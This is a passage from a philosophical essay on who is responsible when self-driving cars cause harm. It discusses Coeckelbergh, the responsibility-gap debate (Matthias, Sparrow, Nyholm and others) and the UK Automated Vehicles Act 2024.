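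Participants were all between 21 and 30, and Colley and colleagues tested only encounters in which the car gave way, so nobody had to deal with a misleading signal. *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (2025) found that signals from the car may also distract some pedestrians. Even so, part of the problem looks like ordinary engineering. A light can show a pedestrian that the car will stop, which is often all she wants to know from a human driver, but it can't show her what the car will do in a situation its designers never foresaw. Coeckelbergh's worry is strongest in those situations.

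### Non-human others and cultural differences

Coeckelbergh and Loh later explored a concept of responsibility that starts from the other instead of the agent. In the traditional concept, as they describe it, someone is responsible for something, before an authority, towards an addressee and by some standard. For example, a thief answers to a judge, under the criminal code, for stealing a book from its owner. They consider this concept relational only in a "thin" sense, because it still centres on the agent and her capacities. But it has the advantage, which they don't mention, that the authority and the addressee are separate, so a court can hold a driver to account for harming someone she never regarded as a person.

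Their "strong" version draws on the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, for whom responsibility begins when the "face" of another person makes a demand that one cannot escape. They report that he thought putting others into categories was the most irresponsible act. A driver who sees a man as dirt can't use this as an excuse, because seeing him that way is already a failure of responsibility. This version handles the "monster" example much better than the 2016 paper does. But the other's face still has to show itself, and Coeckelbergh and Loh leave open whether it can do so through technology. It is unclear how Levinas's account would apply to a passenger behind a car window.

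They also use Bruno Latour, a French thinker who wanted politics to include things as well as people, to argue that the other may be non-human. They aren't sure a machine can be responsible, but they think people could be answerable to one, with humans speaking on its behalf. Feeling responsible to a car then need not be a mistake. For a robotaxi, though, it seems more useful to follow their other suggestion, that a technology can mediate our responsibility to someone else, such as its passengers. They present all of this as exploration and accept that critics may ask for criteria for which non-humans count.

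Coeckelbergh ends the 2016 paper by suggesting that people in different cultures may experience automation differently and have different ideas of responsibility. He thinks mainstream modern Western thought often neglects responsibility-to.

Karpus and colleagues found support for the point about experience. In Japan, 56% of participants chose the fair split with an AI and 66% with a human, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants in Japan who exploited a cooperative AI rated their guilt at 2.5, compared with 0.7 in the United States. The researchers mention Japan's affinity for animism, which would fit Coeckelbergh's remark that animistic habits can turn a machine into a quasi-other, but they didn't test this explanation. They also didn't ask participants what they understood by responsibility, so the study doesn't test his suggestion about the concept itself.

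In *Philosophy*, a summary from his university, LMU Munich, Karpus conjectures that driverless taxis might take off in Tokyo long before Berlin, London or New York. According to Fortune, Waymo was already operating in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin by June 2025, so low levels of guilt among American drivers have not kept robotaxis off the road.

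## The paper and the debate on responsibility gaps

Coeckelbergh's verdicts on who could be responsible for the driving are easiest to compare side by side.

| | Control | Knowledge | Relation to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver of an ordinary car | Yes | Limited by speed and lack of time | Weakened, because cars hide other drivers |
| User under partial automation | Shared with the car | Weakened by lost skill and attention | Weakened, because she engages less |
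| User under full automation | No | Only of the general risks | Usually missing, because she need not engage at all |
| Machine | Yes | Doubtful, since knowing seems to require consciousness | No |

When the car does all the driving, nobody in the table meets all three conditions. This looks like a responsibility gap, a case in which a machine causes harm and no one seems to meet the conditions for being responsible for it. Coeckelbergh doesn't use the term in his 2016 paper, and his ten references don't include Andreas Matthias, who introduced it in 2004, or Robert Sparrow, who made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007.

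A gap exists only if nobody is left to hold responsible, and the table leaves out the manufacturer. Coeckelbergh asks in his introduction whether the user, the manufacturer or the car is responsible when something goes wrong, but he never returns to the manufacturer. We can apply his conditions to an engineer who writes the car's software. She has some control over how it drives and knows a lot about how it works. But she has never seen the pedestrian it hits, so on a strict reading she fails the relational condition as clearly as the driver in the fog does.

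That seems wrong, because the engineer had months to think about pedestrians. Coeckelbergh expects drivers to imagine the people they might affect. If imagining people can count as being aware of them, the engineer can meet the condition at her desk, and his account leaves a smaller responsibility gap than the table suggests.

### Machines that nobody can predict

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts from how we usually divide responsibility for machines. If someone uses a machine as the manual describes, she is responsible for the results, because she knows from the manual what the machine will do and so has control over it. If the machine doesn't work as specified, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is to blame for the fire, but if the candle explodes, we blame the manufacturer.

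Matthias thinks this division fails for machines that keep learning while people use them. Such a machine changes its own rules after it leaves the factory, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do. He imagines a robotic pet that learns to gallop to save battery power, and then injures a child. A machine that learns by trial and error also has to make mistakes to improve, so we can't treat every mistake as a manufacturing fault. He concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to take responsibility for them. Society must either stop using these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face this responsibility gap.

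Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might still be responsible for selling a learning machine without proper warnings. He calls this a different point, but it repeats the objection from earlier choices and might cover many of the cases that worry him.

Coeckelbergh reaches a similar conclusion to Matthias, but from a different premise. Matthias starts from the fact that the maker can't predict what the machine will do, while Coeckelbergh argues that the user becomes a passenger, which would be true even if the car were perfectly predictable. This doesn't create a responsibility gap by itself. Train passengers aren't responsible for the driving either, but a railway company can answer for it. To establish a gap, Coeckelbergh would also need something like Matthias's argument to show that the maker isn't responsible.

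It isn't clear that Matthias's argument can do this for cars. The argument works best for machines that keep learning while in use, and much of what a car does may result from deliberate choices. In the Tempe crash, for example, Uber's engineers had decided in advance to delay hard braking.

Sparrow's argument is more complete than Coeckelbergh's because it covers everyone who might be responsible for an autonomous weapon. As Oimann and Tollon (2025) explain in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Sparrow argues that the programmers could neither control nor predict what the weapon would do after learning from experience. The commanders' orders no longer determine which targets it selects. The machine lacks inner states like ours and can't make the moral demands on us that other people make. Coeckelbergh rules out the machine for much the same reason, but he has no argument like Sparrow's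 about the programmers.

### Making users share the risk

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, whom Coeckelbergh cites, agree that it can be unfair to blame the user of a self-driving car for a crash. They would accept a duty for users to watch the road and step in, but only temporarily and only while users have a real chance of preventing accidents. They cite German figures of about one accident involving injury per 1.46 million kilometres. If self-driving cars do better than that, an idle user is unlikely to stay alert for such a rare event. Blaming her anyway would be a kind of defamation, because it would publicly accuse her of causing, through inattention, a death she could not have prevented.

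But the user still chose to travel by car, knowing that cars sometimes hurt people. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reject holding her personally responsible for any accident her car causes, because every other user took the same risk and had better luck. They would instead hold all users collectively responsible for the risk. Users would pay for the harm through a tax or mandatory insurance, perhaps based partly on miles driven. Manufacturers would keep some liability, as an incentive to improve their cars, but not enough to stop them from developing cars that save lives.

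This proposal fits Coeckelbergh's remark that knowing the general risks may give users "some responsibility", and it specifies what that responsibility could amount to. However, it only determines who pays. If a man's wife dies in a crash and he receives a cheque from an insurance fund, nobody has yet answered to him for her death. This is a serious omission for anyone who thinks, as Coeckelbergh does, that the point of responsibility is that we owe it to others.

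Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, discusses a related worry from the philosopher John Danaher. People who have suffered harm tend to want an individual to punish, and a general tax probably won't satisfy them. Danaher calls the lack of a suitable target a "retribution gap". Oimann and Tollon report a reply from Steven Kraaijeveld, who argues that our urge to punish is a poor guide to who deserves blame. The experiments on blame give this some support, since participants held drivers responsible almost regardless of whether the drivers could have prevented the crash. But Kraaijeveld's reply doesn't address the desire for an explanation, which is different from the desire for revenge.

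### Which human is responsible?

Nyholm thinks many ethicists greatly overestimate the room for responsibility gaps because they treat machines as more independent than they are. He grants that a self-driving car is a fairly sophisticated agent. It pursues a goal, obeys traffic rules and defers to people who can stop or modify it. But it can't discuss its reasons or defend what it did, and its goals come from people. For example, the user decides to go to the supermarket, while designers and lawmakers decide how safely the car should get there. Nyholm concludes that the car collaborates with humans who are in charge of it.

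He compares this to an adult and a child who rob a bank together. The robbery is the adult's idea. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, while the adult supervises and would give orders if necessary. We would hold the adult responsible, even though the child did more.

Two crashes from 2016 show how Nyholm would apply this to cars. In February, a Google test car hit a bus in California, and Google admitted some responsibility. In May, a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, hit a truck that its sensors had missed, and the man in the Tesla died. Tesla replied that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Nyholm thinks each answer can make sense. If the person in the car actively supervises it and would take over when needed, that person is responsible. If the company monitors the car's performance and updates it to drive as the company prefers,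 the people who make and update the car are mainly responsible.

For harder cases, Nyholm suggests asking who supervises the car and who can start it, take over or stop it. He also suggests asking whose preferences its driving style follows, who can best observe how it behaves on the road, and who understands roughly how it works. Ownership and people's roles matter too. He doesn't try to settle how an owner and a manufacturer should split responsibility.

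The bank robbery is an imperfect comparison because the adult wanted the robbery to happen, whereas someone who sends a car to the supermarket doesn't want it to hit anyone. In a closer case, a father tells his child to rake the leaves and the child hits a neighbour with the rake. Whether we blame the father depends on what he could have foreseen and how well he was watching, which are again questions of knowledge and control.

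The Tesla case has a similar problem. Nyholm assumes a supervisor who would step in when necessary, but people are bad at this kind of supervision. His questions are more useful for a robotaxi, where nearly all the answers point to the company. He and Coeckelbergh can agree that the robotaxi's passenger isn't responsible for the driving, and Nyholm can add that the company is.

Nyholm also cites Coeckelbergh as a philosopher who treats cars as independent agents, quoting him as writing that we can assume "all agency is entirely transferred to the machine". The quotation is accurate, but Coeckelbergh is stating an assumption there, which he later qualifies when he discusses partial automation. Nyholm's reading is partly fair, since Coeckelbergh also says that the machine replaces the driver and can "assume agency". But the two are closer on partial automation than the quotation suggests. Their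 main difference is that Coeckelbergh doubts how much a human supervisor can still do.

### One gap or several?

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the term covers at least four problems:

- A culpability gap arises when nobody deserves blame for a harm, for example when no single person could have predicted or prevented an avoidable crash.
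- A moral accountability gap arises when people can't explain their actions to one another, as when a doctor can't say why an AI system reached a diagnosis.
- A public accountability gap arises when citizens can't get an explanation from public agencies.
- An active responsibility gap arises when the people who design, control or use a system are not aware, able or motivated enough to meet their obligations to others.

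Coeckelbergh's claim that others cannot ascribe responsibility to the user describes a culpability gap, although only for her. His claim that she cannot exercise responsibility is close to an active responsibility gap, since it concerns whether people can notice what matters morally and respond to it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci write that, as far as they know, nobody had addressed this gap as such. Coeckelbergh had arguably described a version of it five years earlier, though for people in traffic rather than the engineers, managers and soldiers they mostly discuss.

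This also helps explain why his argument is stronger for exercising responsibility than for ascribing it. He can show that a user can't act responsibly by looking only at the user, but a full culpability gap requires that nobody else deserves blame either.

Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, objects to grouping such different problems under one term, because solving one may leave the others unsolved. For example, an agency could explain its decisions perfectly, yet there might still be nobody to blame for a bad one. He reserves the term "responsibility gap" for a mismatch between how much responsibility the leading theories let us assign and how much we strongly feel someone should bear. If a storm destroys a house even though people took reasonable precautions, there is no gap, because we don't think anyone should bear moral responsibility for the damage.

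By this definition, it matters a great deal whether a crash involving a safe self-driving car is more like harm caused by a storm or by negligence. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare such machines to bridges. A bridge can collapse even though everyone took reasonable care, and we then accept that nobody is to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that we know roughly what reasonable care means for a bridge, but are still arguing about what it means for AI. That's a fair point, though it may matter less as engineers and regulators gain experience with these cars.

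In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) thinks the concept of a responsibility gap is defective and would replace it with two others. An "epistemic responsibility gap" is a difficulty in finding out who is to blame. A "control misalignment" is a problem with how control is distributed, whether or not anyone is to blame.

An earlier paper by Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), *Artificial agents*, gives some of the reasoning behind a change like this. They define a responsibility gap as a case in which an artificial agent does something for which blame is fitting, but no human can be blamed for it, and they deny that such gaps exist. They argue that sometimes the harm was an accident, so there is no blame to assign, and that in other cases philosophers have overlooked indirect blame, which rests on someone's earlier choices. They worry instead about a "control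 gap", in which an agent has causal control over what happens but lacks the moral control it should have, meaning the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them.

The last row of the table describes a control gap quite well. The car controls the driving, but doesn't know what it is doing and can't recognise the people around it as people. Put this way, Coeckelbergh's worry doesn't depend on the weakest part of his argument, which is about whether anyone is to blame after a crash. It also becomes the practical problem of how to make such a car safe enough to let it drive.

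Meaningful human control is one proposed answer, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci take from earlier work by Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. It requires the whole system of people and machines to respond to the relevant human reasons. At least one person involved in the system's design or use must also understand what it can do and their own responsibility for what it does. Coeckelbergh would probably say that this person still doesn't know what is happening on the road. But if the system responds to the right reasons, it's not obvious that anyone needs to know this at every moment.

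### Coeckelbergh joins the debate

In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, Coeckelbergh (2019) cites Matthias and discusses the responsibility gap by name. He keeps the control and knowledge conditions but now assumes that only humans can be responsible. In his view, machines may act, but they have neither free will nor awareness of what they do, so responsibility stays with the humans who develop and use them.

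This inference is too quick, because if a machine can't be responsible, perhaps nobody is, as when a storm causes damage. Coeckelbergh partly recognises this when he goes on to ask whether humans can always take responsibility and, if so, which humans.

One difficulty is the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to tell who is responsible. For the Tempe crash, Coeckelbergh lists the software developers, the carmaker, Uber, the car's user, the pedestrian and the state of Arizona. He adds a problem of "many things". For example, a faulty sensor may contribute to a plane crash through its interaction with the software, so investigators have to find out who was responsible for each part and for the connections between them. Some of the software may also be so old that nobody can trace who wrote it.

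His treatment of knowledge also changes. In 2016 he mainly asked whether the driver knows what is happening around her. In 2019 he pointed out that Aristotle's list of things an agent may be ignorant of includes the instrument she is using. Someone who travels in a self-driving car every day without knowing how it makes decisions is, in a sense, ignorant of what she is doing. This standard seems a bit demanding, since few drivers understand how their brakes work. The argument is more convincing when applied to a judge who relies on a risk score she can't explain.

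The biggest change is to responsibility-to. Coeckelbergh argues that people who use or develop AI owe an explanation to those it affects, who may demand one or have others demand it for them. A human has to give the explanation, and the technology only needs to be transparent enough to make that possible. He no longer requires the agent to have perceived the other person at the time. An engineer who never saw the pedestrian can still owe her family an answer, and so can a driver who saw her as "dirt". This is much closer to Duff's view of responsibility as answerability, and it avoids the worst problem with the 2016 account. Coeckelbergh and Loh moved further in the same direction a year later.

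Coeckelbergh's later paper mostly leaves out the first-person experience that made the 2016 paper unusual. An explanation after a crash doesn't help a driver notice a cyclist beforehand, so the later paper doesn't replace the earlier one's account of exercising responsibility.

Oimann and Tollon place Coeckelbergh among the philosophers who deny that there is a responsibility gap. They think that, for him, our practices of holding people responsible determine who is responsible, and they quote the 2016 paper's claim that the conditions for responsibility depend on how situations and other people appear. But he means how they appear to the driver, and this determines whether she can be responsible. He then says that others cannot ascribe responsibility to her if she fails the conditions, which is the reverse of the view Oimann and Tollon attribute to him. He does not deny the gap in 2019 either,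 when he writes that it is unclear how to deal with systems too fast for humans to intervene and asks whether we should use them at all.

### Users and companies in British law

Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a "user-in-charge" is someone in an authorised automated vehicle who is in a position to control it but is not doing so because its self-driving feature is on. In certain circumstances she can claim immunity from prosecution for offences that arise from the way the car drives, according to SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, and the company behind the car, such as its manufacturer, is primarily responsible instead. On journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems, as CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains. Parliament has accepted something like the passenger argument without leaving a responsibility gap,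 since a company answers for the driving. Drivers who use assistance systems remain in charge, and Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* suggests that new marketing rules, due to take effect on 7 January 2027, are meant to stop companies from obscuring this distinction. The part of the Act on users-in-charge is not yet in force, and the official text still marks it as "prospective". The Department for Transport has said it will implement the legislation in the second half of 2027, as Auto Express reported in *Driverless cars won't get UK green light until 2027*, and in September 2026 Carrilho, writing for Net Zero Compare, still gave 2027 as the target.
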